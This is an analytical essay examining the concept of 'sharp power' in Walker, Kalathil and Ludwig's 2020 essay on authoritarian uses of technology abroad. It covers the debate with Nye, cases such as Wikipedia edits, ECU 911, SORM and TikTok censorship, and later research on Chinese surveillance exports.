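# "The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power": Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig on authoritarian uses of technology

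## What is sharp power, and how does it differ from soft power?

In *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power*, Christopher Walker, Shanthi Kalathil and Jessica Ludwig argue that authoritarian governments, above all those of China and Russia, use technology to censor, manipulate and watch people beyond their own borders, and that democracies were slow to see it. The essay appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2020, when all three worked at the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a US foundation that has given grants to support democracy abroad since 1983. Critics of the essay's central idea often point out that almost all of the NED's money comes from the US government. The NED describes itself as a private non-profit that receives a yearly appropriation from Congress through the State Department, with an independent board deciding how to spend it.

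### Soft power and hard power

The idea of sharp power is a reaction to "soft power", a term the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye introduced in 1990 for the ability to affect others by attraction and persuasion. Its counterpart, hard power, works by threats, force or payment. In his 2018 article *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Nye illustrates the difference with a wallet. A robber who takes it at gunpoint is using hard power, because the owner's opinions make no difference, while someone who tries to talk the owner into giving it away is using soft power, because success depends on what the owner thinks.

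Soft power can serve bad ends as well as good ones. Nye's example is Osama bin Laden, whose ideas won over the September 11 hijackers without threats or payment. Nye values soft power because it leaves people a choice. Over the years, though, journalists and officials stretched the term to cover nearly anything a state did abroad short of military force. China's leaders also adopted it. In 2007 President Hu Jintao told the Communist Party's congress that culture should form part of the country's soft power, and heavy spending followed.

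### Why Walker and Ludwig wanted a third term

By 2017, China had spent tens of billions of dollars on broadcasters, exchanges and language institutes, and Russia had built the television network RT, yet neither country was well liked. Nye cites the Soft Power 30, an index that ranked China 25th and Russia 26th out of 30 countries. As soft power, the programmes were failing. But Walker argued in the Taipei Times (2018) that the two governments were gaining influence abroad without relying mainly on armies or economic coercion, and without winning anybody over, so they had to be doing something that neither of Nye's terms covered. Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2018) add in *Forget Hearts and Minds* that it would be strange for governments to waste growing sums year after year without changing course.

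That last step is weak because governments do keep paying for things that don't work. Nye sees in the same record a minimal return on Chinese spending of about $10 billion a year. What the programmes actually did is better evidence.

This was the subject of the National Endowment for Democracy's December 2017 report *Sharp Power*, in which Walker and Ludwig set out the term at length. For the report, think tanks in Buenos Aires, Warsaw and Bratislava catalogued Chinese and Russian activity in the young democracies of Argentina, Peru, Poland and Slovakia. They covered media, universities, culture and policy institutes, drawing on earlier studies, interviews, themes in the press and on social media, and events held by universities and cultural bodies.

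Much of what they found looks harmless individually. Private newspapers in Argentina carried *China Watch*, a supplement from the state-run *China Daily*. Peru's public television channel showed documentaries from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, in prime time during a 2016 summit in Lima. The four countries had a total of thirteen Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres inside foreign universities. These mostly taught Chinese and showed films. But shortly after Slovakia's President Andrej Kiska met the Dalai Lama in 2016, the institute at the Slovak University of Technology and the Chinese embassy co-sponsored an exhibition called "A Chinese Story: Chinese Tibet".

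Russia had less money and worked differently. Few people in Central Europe followed Russian state media directly, but in Poland third-party websites picked up the stories. Some of these sites were run by Poles who had their own reasons for liking the message, and readers who would have distrusted a Russian source were less wary of a local one.

An inventory can show what two governments tried, but not what they achieved. Walker and Ludwig concede that nobody can assess foreign influence in isolation from domestic politics. Jacek Kucharczyk, who wrote the Polish chapter, attributed his country's democratic decline mainly to local causes.

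Walker and Ludwig chose the word "sharp" because these efforts "pierce, penetrate, or perforate" a country's political and information environment. They also had stealth in mind, and compared the techniques to the tip of a dagger or a syringe. In *The Meaning of Sharp Power*, their companion article for *Foreign Affairs*, they argued that democracies had become complacent because they relied on the idea of soft power.

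The 2020 essay gives the settled definition, in which sharp power seeks "to impair free expression, to compromise and neutralize independent institutions" and "to distort the political environment". Walker (2018), in *What Is “Sharp Power”?*, had described censorship and manipulation as the means and a narrower, distorted public debate as the effect. This small change matters because a definition by aims, unlike one by effects, requires some knowledge of what a government wants.

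The idea of sharp power rests on an asymmetry between open and authoritarian countries. Universities, publishers and broadcasters in an open society can take foreign money, partners and content, and the society would be less open if they couldn't. China and Russia make full use of that access abroad while shielding their own publics from outside political and cultural influence. Walker argues that the Soviet Union had fewer such opportunities because the economies and media of the two Cold War blocs were far less connected.

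Walker's main example in 2018 came from Australia. In April 2014 the international arm of the country's public broadcaster, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), announced a deal with the Shanghai Media Group, a Chinese state-backed conglomerate. Under the deal, the ABC would get better access to Chinese audiences than any Western broadcaster before it. In return, ABC managers agreed to remove news and current affairs that Beijing found objectionable from the Mandarin-language service, both in Australia and overseas. ABC journalists objected, press coverage was negative, and new executives restored the news within a year.

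Similarly, in August 2017, China's press regulator threatened to block all of Cambridge University Press's journals in China, and the publisher removed roughly 300 articles from a Chinese website that hosted the *China Quarterly*. It reversed the decision after academics and civil society groups protested.

The point of both episodes was to keep certain subjects out of view, which had little to do with making China attractive and would not show up in an opinion poll. So Walker and colleagues proposed counting known instances of censorship and manipulation instead of using polls. The count would miss a lot, since a scholar who quietly drops a topic leaves no record of it.

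### Deception or effect?

Nye accepted that the threat was real but disputed that sharp power was a separate category. He defined it as "the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes" and considered it a kind of hard power. All persuasion frames information, he argued, but a serious enough deception takes away any meaningful choice, as hard power does.

Nye therefore distinguishes soft power from sharp power by its openness. When RT or Xinhua, China's official news agency, broadcasts abroad under its own name, he calls that soft power and thinks democracies should accept it even when the message is unwelcome. When China Radio International covertly backs radio stations (33 in 14 countries, according to Nye in the Asia Times, 2018), he calls that sharp power and wants it exposed. He applies the same test to the United States. Its secret funding for anticommunist parties in Italy's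 1948 election was sharp power, and so was the CIA's covert support for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, a Cold War organisation of anticommunist intellectuals.

Walker thinks Nye's definition is too narrow. "Information warfare", he wrote in the Taipei Times, is only part of what these governments do. In the Cambridge case, the Chinese regulator made a threat about market access without deceiving anyone. That is ordinary hard power in Nye's scheme, but Walker counts it as sharp power because a publisher ended up suppressing scholarship. Some of Nye's own examples don't fit the deception test well either, since they don't require a lie. He says that exchange programmes shade into sharp power when a government manipulates visas to discourage criticism, and that a Confucius Institute does so when it infringes academic freedom.

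Nye and Kalathil recommended similar responses to sharp power. The Pacific Council's *Democracies Should Fight Sharp Power with Soft Power* (2018) summarizes a discussion in which both wanted universities to be more open about their Chinese partnerships and warned democracies against copying authoritarian methods.

CGTN, which broadcasts openly under its own name, illustrates the disagreement. By Nye's test, its broadcasts in a democracy are soft power, because viewers know who is speaking and can discount it or change the channel. If a local station ran the same programme and concealed its origin, that would be sharp power. Nye also cares about editorial independence, but mainly as a source of credibility. The BBC has government backing, but people believe it because it is independent enough.

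Walker, by then at the Center for European Policy Analysis, returned to the distinction in *Christopher Walker Revisits Sharp Power*, an April 2026 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast. He says that an international broadcaster can exert either sharp or soft power, depending on who controls its content and whether it widens debate or shuts parts of it out. He counts the US-funded Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia as soft power because they bring a range of voices to places that do not permit one. He treats CGTN differently because a ruling party with no meaningful checks or competition decides what it can cover.

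However, a state can control content without narrowing what audiences can learn. When Peru's public channel showed those CGTN documentaries in 2016, the Chinese party-state controlled the content, but Peruvian viewers kept every other source they already had. It is not obvious that the information available to them narrowed, unless the documentaries displaced other programmes or the channel covered China less critically afterwards. Walker's case is stronger for Chinese state media in Africa. According to his 2018 essay, African editors at the bureaus there work under a second set of editors in Beijing, who can reject or alter stories that touch Chinese interests, so the audience plainly loses some reporting. Nye's test, whether a broadcaster discloses its backer, is much easier to apply, but it does not cover what an honestly labelled channel leaves out.

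### Is it only a name for the West's rivals?

Chinese officials took the term as a smear. At a briefing in March 2018, Wang Guoqing, spokesman for China's top political advisory body, complained that people see soft or smart power in the cultural exchanges of other countries, but with China "it's sharp power with motives" (Zheng, 2018, *Beijing blasts Western critics who ‘smear China’ with the term sharp power*). The Beijing Review (2018), a Chinese state magazine, described the charge as "double standards and Cold War thinking".

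Later attacks targeted Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig's employer, the National Endowment for Democracy (NED). In *The National Endowment for Democracy* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls NED the US government's "white gloves", puts its appropriation for the 2023 fiscal year at $315 million, and accuses Walker by name of lying to a congressional committee. It also quotes the American writer William Blum, who said the idea was for NED to do "somewhat overtly" what the CIA had long done covertly. By Nye's test that is nearly a defence of NED, because he distinguishes soft power from sharp power by its openness.

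*What Sharp Power?*, a blog post from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, makes the complaint more carefully. It argues that Walker and Ludwig define sharp power by who uses it, while Nye defines it by how and why it is used. The 2017 report gives this some support, since Walker and Ludwig acknowledge that Russia and China carry out some normal public diplomacy but add that the two political systems "invariably and fundamentally" colour all of it. The blogger prefers the term "unsmart power", meaning a clumsy mixture of soft and hard power, and asks how Chinese New Year celebrations could serve a hostile purpose. NED's researchers offer a partial example from Buenos Aires, where the Chinese embassy worked behind the scenes to turn a grassroots celebration, organised by a mostly Taiwanese Chinatown, into a high-profile event about the People's Republic. This is certainly manipulation, but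 the Taiwanese may be more likely than others to consider it hostile.

In *Sharp power* (2020), Anastasia Makhmud, a postgraduate at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, argues that the concept divides soft power into "ours" and "theirs", and that it is ideological and has no scientific value. Most of her examples are American. Gene Sharp, the theorist of non-violent resistance, wrote a manual for bringing down dictatorships, which Western writers classify as soft power. She says the National Endowment for Democracy influenced elections in Nicaragua in 1990 and Mongolia in 1996. The United States made RT register as a foreign agent, and Congress let distributors drop Russian state channels despite their contracts. She concludes that practically every country uses such methods, but that only some are said to use sharp power.

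These examples are not equally strong. Sharp published his manual openly, and it teaches people to defy governments that silence them, so it would not count as sharp power under Nye's test or Walker's. The treatment of RT is more of a problem for the claim that democracies leave themselves open than for the definition of sharp power. Even there, some asymmetry remains, since Russia has banned NED, according to a footnote in Makhmud's own article. The elections are the hardest example to judge, because foreign help for one side can distort a country's politics whoever sends it. A fair judgment would depend on how openly NED gave the help and what it paid for.

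The countries described as using sharp power are not all rivals of the West, though none is a democracy. Walker and colleagues apply the label to Saudi Arabia, a US partner, which withdrew funding for 15,000 Saudi students in Canada in August 2018 after Canada's foreign ministry criticised Saudi Arabia's treatment of human rights activists. Walker's 2018 essay adds Azerbaijan and its "caviar diplomacy" towards members of the Council of Europe's assembly.

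In 2026, Justin Kempf, who hosts Democracy Paradox, asked Walker whether democracies also use sharp power. Walker answered that one should look at the effects of the engagement and how a state exercises its power, and that authoritarian governments typically want to manipulate, control and censor. He acknowledged that some people in democracies might be tempted to sideline voices, which he called "deeply inadvisable", but he named no democracy that had done so. Kempf then brought up Sefton Delmer, whose British radio broadcasts aimed to manipulate German listeners during the Second World War, and asked whether democracies should be more aggressive today. Walker said they should safeguard their values and also retake the initiative, but he did not discuss Delmer.

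Nye was willing to call the CIA's Cold War operations sharp power. It is less clear that they meet Walker's test, because funding anticommunist intellectuals may well have added voices to the debate, even though the CIA hid that it was paying for them.

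## How does the essay say authoritarian states use technology abroad?

Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig start from a prediction that went wrong. In 1990 the political scientist Dankwart Rustow wrote that democracies had thrived on the growing flow of messages and goods across borders, while "dictatorships had difficulty isolating themselves from it". Recent history was on Rustow's side. Smuggled cassettes had carried banned voices into the Soviet Union, and when the internet arrived, many people assumed it would do the same job on a larger scale. (Kalathil had looked hard at that assumption in a 2003 book with Taylor Boas, *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*.)

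Walker and colleagues accept that the internet made it easier to speak and organise in authoritarian countries. But they argue that democracies failed to see that authoritarian governments could also reach into open societies through the platforms, suppliers and markets they share. China and Russia did so with methods they had first tried on their own citizens.

The evidence for that sequence is better for Russia than for China. Citing the journalist Peter Pomerantsev, the authors write that the main task of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company notorious for its part in US election campaigns, was to troll Putin's opponents inside Russia. On China they say only that paid trolls "are believed to be behind" a wave of misleading posts aimed at Taiwanese voters in 2018, citing a newspaper column. They also point to Saudi Arabia, which Facebook linked to hundreds of accounts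 and pages posing as ordinary citizens or news outlets in the Middle East and North Africa. Expensive spyware had targeted critics of the Saudi and Emirati governments who lived in Canada and Britain, in attacks that experts thought were probably state-linked.

### Wikipedia and Daryl Morey

The essay opens with Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which supplies many of the answers that search engines and voice assistants give. Miller (2019), in *China and Taiwan clash over Wikipedia edits*, reported for the BBC almost 1,600 tendentious edits across 22 politically sensitive articles. Someone had changed the description of Taiwan from "a state in East Asia" to a province of the People's Republic of China. In the Mandarin version, someone had rewritten the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests as counter-revolutionary riots that the authorities put down. The Chinese government blocks Wikipedia for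 ordinary users, so whoever made the edits was writing mostly for readers elsewhere.

Miller could not show who that was. The evidence for government involvement was circumstantial. Two Chinese academics had called for training editors who would "adhere to socialist values", and an official at a party-controlled publishing group had made a similar case, but people who call for a campaign may not know of one already under way. Lokman Tsui of the Chinese University of Hong Kong told Miller that patriotic Chinese living abroad could conceivably have made the edits, but he thought it wrong to ignore the government's wider strategy. In an interview for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, Miller said nothing had turned up "that directly tied these edits back" to the Chinese government (Indy beetle and Smallbones, 2019, *The BBC looks at Chinese government editing*).

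Walker and colleagues report this doubt fairly, but they leave out that other editors used the same open editing to reverse the Taiwan change, and that the entry flipped back and forth over a single day. The threats that Miller describes, which the essay doesn't mention, are more worrying because an editor who quits out of fear can't reverse anything. Taiwanese editors told a colleague that someone had released their personal information, and some received death threats. BBC News' *Wikipedia in Chinese editing war of words* later reported that Wikipedia's governing body had banned seven pro-Beijing editors and stripped twelve more of their administrative powers, over accusations that they had bullied and intimidated pro-democracy editors. That makes the pressure on editors easier to believe, but it doesn't show whether any official was behind it.

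Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig think the regime's involvement was "more clearly visible" in the case of Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, who tweeted support for the Hong Kong protesters on October 4, 2019. They are plainly right about half of the story, in which China's basketball association, state media and corporate sponsors publicly cut their cooperation with the Rockets, much as the press regulator had threatened Cambridge University Press.

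The other half is the abuse on Twitter, where pro-Chinese-government accounts mentioned Morey more than 16,000 times, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Sports Business Daily (2019) summarised. Ben Nimmo, who studied disinformation at the Atlantic Council, thought people had written many of the posts and attributed the abuse to a "troll mob" more than to bots. The Journal's data, nearly 169,000 tweets, came from Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University. "I'm not saying this is a state-affiliated operation," Linvill told the paper, in remarks that the Daily Caller News Foundation reprinted, but he added that he had only seen so many brand-new accounts used at one time in state-affiliated operations.

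A later analysis of the tweets, *Social media trolls as faux third-party agents of image repair* (2023), concluded that China had run a disinformation campaign. But the researchers identified probable trolls by their accounts' low activity, which would also catch real people who had joined Twitter to take part in the row. They also found that the trolls persuaded few genuine users, and that more genuine users sided with Morey after he apologised.

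### Surveillance for sale

It is much clearer who is involved with surveillance equipment, because the companies advertise. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells "safe-city" systems, which are packages of cameras, networks and analysis software for policing. Walker and colleagues, relying on a 2019 index by Steven Feldstein, note that municipalities in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain have them. Such counts depend heavily on what the researcher includes. Greitens (2020) counts only platforms that combine and analyse data for police and public security, which excludes cities that have only bought Chinese cameras. Walker and colleagues do not claim that police in any of the four European countries misused the equipment.

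Russia's main export, SORM, is less visible. The system, whose Russian initials stand for "system for operative investigative activities", gives the security services direct access to a country's communications. Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) explains how it works. The law requires every telephone and internet company to install monitoring equipment on its network. A data link connects this equipment to a control panel at the security service, where an officer can search traffic by name, phone number, email address or location. The company never learns whom the officer is watching. Russia began with telephone calls in the early 1990s, then extended the system to internet traffic. The latest version also stores records of who contacted whom in a searchable database.

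That design removes the person who might otherwise ask to see a warrant. In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Zakharov v. Russia* that Russian law on intercepting mobile calls had too few safeguards against abuse and violated the right to private life, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court* (2016). The court was concerned that the system kept no accessible logs of searches, which makes an unauthorised search almost impossible to investigate.

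Walker and colleagues place the buyers of SORM-style systems in Latin America, the Middle East and "especially postcommunist Eurasia". The emphasis on Eurasia seems right. Recorded Future names Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua as customers of Russian suppliers, and FIIA's *Russia's new digital authoritarianism* (2026) finds that Russia exports its censorship tools mainly to countries that already cooperate closely with it. Popova's *Russia exports digital surveillance despite sanctions* says the clients also include democracies. The essay's other Russian example is a sales pitch at a summit for African leaders in Sochi, where a representative of Russia's arms-export agency called its facial-recognition systems "the most precise in the world".

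Walker and colleagues' fullest example is ECU 911, Ecuador's national network of surveillance cameras. Huawei and CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned company, built it, and a loan from Beijing paid for it. Ecuador's government presented it as a tool for policing and emergencies. In April 2019 the New York Times revealed that the country's intelligence agency could also watch the footage. Kessel (2019), in *In a Secret Bunker in the Andes*, describes how the reporters found out. Before filming an interview at the agency's unmarked bunker, he adjusted what he thought was a dimmer switch and discovered that a wall was actually a window.

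The agency, Senain, had a reputation for spying on and intimidating journalists, activists and political opponents under President Rafael Correa, who had created both Senain and ECU 911. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, said that month that the previous government had used the system for espionage, according to Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022). The reporters had independent evidence of Senain's access, so they did not have to rely on Moreno, who had obvious reasons to accuse his predecessor.

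TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019) reports that the Times doubted whether Ecuador's surveillance system worked, because the country had too few cameras and too few people to watch them. Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola still bought versions of it. Huawei said it was not responsible for how governments use its technology, according to UNAM's *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*.

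### Data, apps and rules

The authors also write that when Chinese state-linked firms provide facial recognition, translation or data-visualisation software abroad, the party-state "may gain access to the data these systems process". They rely on Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose 2019 report is about the translation company Global Tone Communications Technology (GTCOM). GTCOM's parent is a state-owned enterprise under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department.

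Hoffman's own summary, *Engineering consent* (Open Forum), explains the theory. People willingly give text to a translation tool because it is useful. GTCOM keeps what it translates, adds material from news and social media in more than 65 languages, and turns it all into products for government and corporate clients, including propaganda and intelligence tools. The company claims to collect 10 terabytes a day through one platform alone and two to three petabytes a year, but 10 terabytes a day would come to more than 3.6 petabytes a year, so these look like marketing figures. Zheng, in *China harvesting data on global scale, Australian report warns*, adds that GTCOM had a cooperation agreement with Haiyun Data, which supplies police in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs en masse.

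GTCOM's ownership is well documented, but some of the claims about its data collection are inferences. Its software is built into other companies' products, including Alibaba's cloud translation service, and Hoffman argued that it would not be surprising if GTCOM collected data through all of them, according to the translation-industry publication Slator. That is a reasonable suspicion, given who owns the company. Walker and colleagues say only that this "may" happen, and they give no example of the party using such data to influence anyone abroad.

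Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig are also concerned about apps that companies developed under Chinese censorship. WeChat combines messaging, payments and much else, and younger people in China find it hard to live without. It restricts political content and makes surveillance easier, for instance by requiring some users to submit a face scan. They write that China is increasingly packaging this model for foreign audiences through the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, but they name no country that has adopted it.

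Their evidence on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, is much better. In September 2019 the Guardian published leaked documents in which the company told its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and other subjects sensitive to Beijing. TikTok's reply did not dispute that the rules had existed, but said the company had since replaced them with "localised approaches". Walker and colleagues put this reply in an endnote, where many readers will miss it. Users outside China had no way of knowing about the rules. This example fits the idea of sharp power better than any other in the essay, because a company was quietly applying one government's taboos to other countries' conversations. We still don't know whether any official asked for the rules or the company wrote them to stay out of trouble.

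The most ambitious project is to change the internet's rules for everyone by promoting cybersovereignty, the doctrine that each state may control the internet and the information within its borders. Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig write that people used to dismiss this idea as "a dictator's pipe dream", but technology executives now almost take a divided internet for granted. When the essay was written, Russia had just passed a "sovereign internet law" that made it easier to block sites and shut down access. Abroad, Russia has used treaty proposals and intergovernmental forums to promote a definition of cybersecurity that covers control of information as well as protection against hacking.

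The wording matters because nearly every government wants to stop hackers. If a treaty treats a critical article as the same kind of threat as a computer virus, a government that censors the article can say it is following international rules. The proposals are public, so Russia's aims are clear, but their influence is harder to establish. Governments that censor the internet may have adopted the doctrine because it suited them, and might have censored just as much without it.

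### Artificial intelligence in the essay

Walker and colleagues mention AI in only two sentences of the essay's main text. They write that Russia and China are building up their capacity in fields such as AI that are "key to manipulating public perceptions", so their ability to curate what people see is likely to keep growing, especially where local media are weak. They do not explain how AI would help them do this. They also write that deepfakes (fabricated video and audio of events that never happened), combined with messages that target individuals using their personal data, are "likely to further erode" any shared notion of objective truth. They give no example of a government having done this.

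A passage in between covers machine learning, in which programs find patterns in large quantities of data. Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig write that it already powers facial recognition and predictive tools in criminal justice, and lets authorities use the data people leave when they shop online or join a loyalty scheme. They then ask how future democratic activists will protect themselves from heart monitors, smart speakers and vacuum cleaners that map floor plans. The passage covers private companies as well as governments, and most of it would apply in any country.

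The essay's main cases did not need AI, except for GTCOM, which uses it to process the data it collects. People edited Wikipedia, and people seem to have written many of the tweets at Morey. In Ecuador, officers watched screens, and facial recognition had not yet been introduced. In these other cases, AI was mainly a reason to expect that the problem would get worse.

### Is an open sale sharp power?

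Walker and colleagues write that autocracies "cannot simply will into existence overseas replicas of their surveillance states". They argue that a technology's effects depend on who uses it, the legal safeguards in the country that buys it, and whether democracies defend their values in international bodies. They also do not consider technology from democracies inherently safe. Western researchers and companies, "wittingly or not", supplied know-how and money for the repression in Xinjiang, and Google worked on a censored search engine for China. They think open societies have an advantage because people can object. A whistleblower exposed the Google project, and San Francisco barred city agencies from using facial recognition without formal review and public disclosure.

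These qualifications are sensible, but they make it harder to see why selling cameras counts as sharp power. A Chinese company might openly sell a surveillance system to a government that wants one. The authors define sharp power by its aims, and the company's obvious aim is to make a sale. If the buyer then spies on journalists, the buyer has impaired free expression, and no foreigner had to force a way in. An open sale is also not censorship or manipulation, the usual means of sharp power.

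Walker could reply that we should look at effects, as he did in his 2026 interview with Democracy Paradox, but that test is too broad. It would count the surveillance of an Ecuadorean journalist as sharp power, whatever Huawei intended, because the journalist is less free to speak. It would also mean that the Western companies that helped to equip the police in Xinjiang were exercising sharp power against China, which is surely not what Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig mean.

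A better reply is that China gains from a world in which mass surveillance is normal. Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig come close to this when they warn that "authoritarian styles of social management" are becoming part of the world's technological architecture, but they say this holds "even if" the authoritarian powers do not explicitly seek to remake the world in their own image. That may be true, but it leaves out the intent that their definition requires.

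A sale would meet the definition if the supplier kept hidden access to the system and used it to watch exiles, or if a government used a customer country's dependence to keep that country's officials and broadcasters quiet. SORM comes closer to this than ECU 911. Recorded Future thinks Moscow can probably get into systems that Russian suppliers have installed abroad, because of those suppliers' ties to the security services and the value of the data, but it does not document a case. Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) describes how Ecuador came to depend on China for technology, finance and operations. That dependence gives Beijing leverage, but the essay has no example of Beijing using it to silence an Ecuadorean, or of Chinese officials watching through the cameras.

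In *The Chinese Surveillance State in Latin America*, Vila Seoane and Álvarez Velasco study ECU 911 and a project in Argentina. They complain that much of the writing on exported Chinese surveillance lacks empirical research, and they argue for judging each project in its own setting. Based on the essay, ECU 911 looks like Chinese help for a government that wanted to watch its own citizens. This is bad, but it isn't sharp power, and exposing China's role would not fix it, because the people who most needed restraining were in Ecuador's government.

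## Has later research borne the essay out?

Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig argued mostly from single cases, such as ECU 911 and the tweets at Daryl Morey. Researchers have since collected records of more than a thousand surveillance deals, and have compared Americans' exposure to Russian trolls with their later opinions. The work on surveillance exports mostly supports the essay, although researchers attribute the spread of the technology to the buyers as much as to China. The evidence that online manipulation changes opinions is much weaker.

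### How common is AI surveillance?

The essay's point about European safe cities came from Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), an index of 176 countries for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Feldstein used news reports, company documents and other public sources to record whether each government was using safe-city systems, facial recognition or "smart policing" software. At least 75 were using one or more. Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance in 63 countries, and Huawei alone in at least 50.

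Walker and colleagues left out the findings that fit their argument less well. US companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 32 countries, with IBM in eleven and Palantir in nine, and firms from France, Germany, Israel and Japan also sold it. Among advanced democracies, 51% had AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies.

That doesn't mean democracies are the worse offenders. Feldstein recorded whether a system was present, not how large it was or whether the police used it lawfully, and he thought autocratic governments were more likely to abuse it. His European examples also need some caution because they came from case studies on Huawei's own website. In the French town of Valenciennes, Huawei had given a system away to show what it could do.

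The count is shaky. IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, objects in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index mixes AI with ordinary cameras. The index's sources included two 2009 case studies, from China and South Korea, about network cameras with no AI. IPVM also thought the index missed a great deal, because Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, was by then selling AI cameras in virtually every country. Feldstein removed the faulty sources. He replied that he wanted to document governments using AI at scale, such as a thousand facial-recognition cameras linked to a security centre, and that he learned little from a police department with a few standalone cameras. This answers the complaint about missing sales well, but the percentages are still best read as rough.

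The general picture did not change much afterwards. In *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (NED, 2022), Feldstein, Ferreyra and Krivokapić say that slightly more democracies than autocracies have AI surveillance. They worry most about countries that mix democratic and autocratic features, where cheap Chinese exports are available and legal protection is weak.

### Who buys from China, and when?

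*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, provides a better record of the trade. They began with the 1,300 references behind Feldstein's index and could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313, though Feldstein never meant every reference to count as a deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies he named, and of others on a commercial list of 2,878 surveillance firms. This gave them 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215.

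China therefore leads, but not by an enormous margin, at least in the number of deals. American firms may also keep quiet about selling to dictators, although the economists got similar results when they excluded the United States.

In the raw totals, the average mature democracy also imported surveillance AI more often, 18 times over the period compared with between eight and nine for the average autocracy or weak democracy. But mature democracies are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared these imports with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robots and genomic products, and adjusted for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller.

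Measured that way, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but only by about three percentage points for any given pair of countries. The gap is much larger for China's exports. Compared with its sales of other frontier technologies, China's surveillance AI is 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. US exports show no such gap. Chinese aid does not explain the difference.

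The timing of the purchases is more revealing. Beraja and colleagues tracked autocracies and weak democracies year by year, using a database of news events to measure political unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a country imported Chinese surveillance AI in the same year was seven to ten percentage points higher. These countries had not been buying more before the unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in imports of surveillance AI from the United States, but imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar one.

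The simplest version of this estimate is only borderline significant, and its broad measure of unrest includes "disapproval" and "demands" as well as protests and violence. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the usual sales pitch about crime and traffic, because a government that wanted cameras to manage traffic would have no particular reason to buy them in a year of protests.

Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in turbulent years also saw the quality of their elections decline. Of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused this. They think a government that decides to tighten political control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Imports from the United States in turbulent years were associated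 with a similar, though less certain, decline, which suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than which country supplies the technology.

None of this requires a plan by the Chinese government. It may be subsidising sales to friendly autocrats, but Beraja and colleagues say they cannot test that with their data. They can show that governments buy the technology when they feel threatened, and that China sells what they want.

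### What happens after Huawei arrives?

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examines what governments did with the equipment after they bought it. It draws on a record of 153 Huawei projects, worth roughly $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017.

Carter and Carter use a method called generalised synthetic control to estimate what would have happened to each recipient without Huawei. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because repression might have increased anyway, and so would a comparison with other countries, because recipients tend to be poorer, more populous and closer to China. Carter and Carter first estimate the trends that countries without a project had in common. They then find the mixture of those trends that best reproduces the recipient's record over at least five years before its project, and carry that mixture forward.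 The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and the recipient's actual record.

The repression measures come from V-Dem, whose experts score each country every year. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all rose after a Huawei project, each by 20% to 25% of the average difference between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for political posts rose by about 10% of that difference. The effects took a year or two to appear and then mostly held steady or grew.

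Carter and Carter checked whether the experts had simply assumed the worst about countries with a large Chinese presence. They looked at Chinese development aid and weapons, and found that neither had a similar effect on the scores. Wider internet access by itself didn't either. Separate ratings by Freedom House, a US group that monitors political rights, gave much the same result as V-Dem's.

The technical explanation is that Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect the traffic passing through them and can block parts of it. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, and in at least 18 of those they have been used for censorship. Communications made up about 90% of the projects by value, so the study is mainly about telephone and internet networks and provides little evidence about cameras and even less about AI. Only 40 countries received a project worth $250,000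 or more, which is a small sample to divide into autocracies and democracies.

Sometimes Huawei provided staff as well as equipment. In Uganda, police were tracking Bobi Wine, a musician who had become the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. Carter and Carter, drawing on press investigations, describe how Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them intercept Wine's encrypted messages and follow his movements. Huawei's employees took part in the spying, which goes well beyond openly selling cameras. But they did this for the Ugandan police, and nothing in the account suggests that Beijing asked them to.

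Carter and Carter write that they found "no clear or consistent effect" in democracies, which is more accurate than the "no effect" in their summary. Filtering rose a little in democracies too, and the rise was statistically significant at the lowest threshold for project size. The estimates for social media monitoring were between half and three-quarters as large in democracies as in autocracies, but much less certain.

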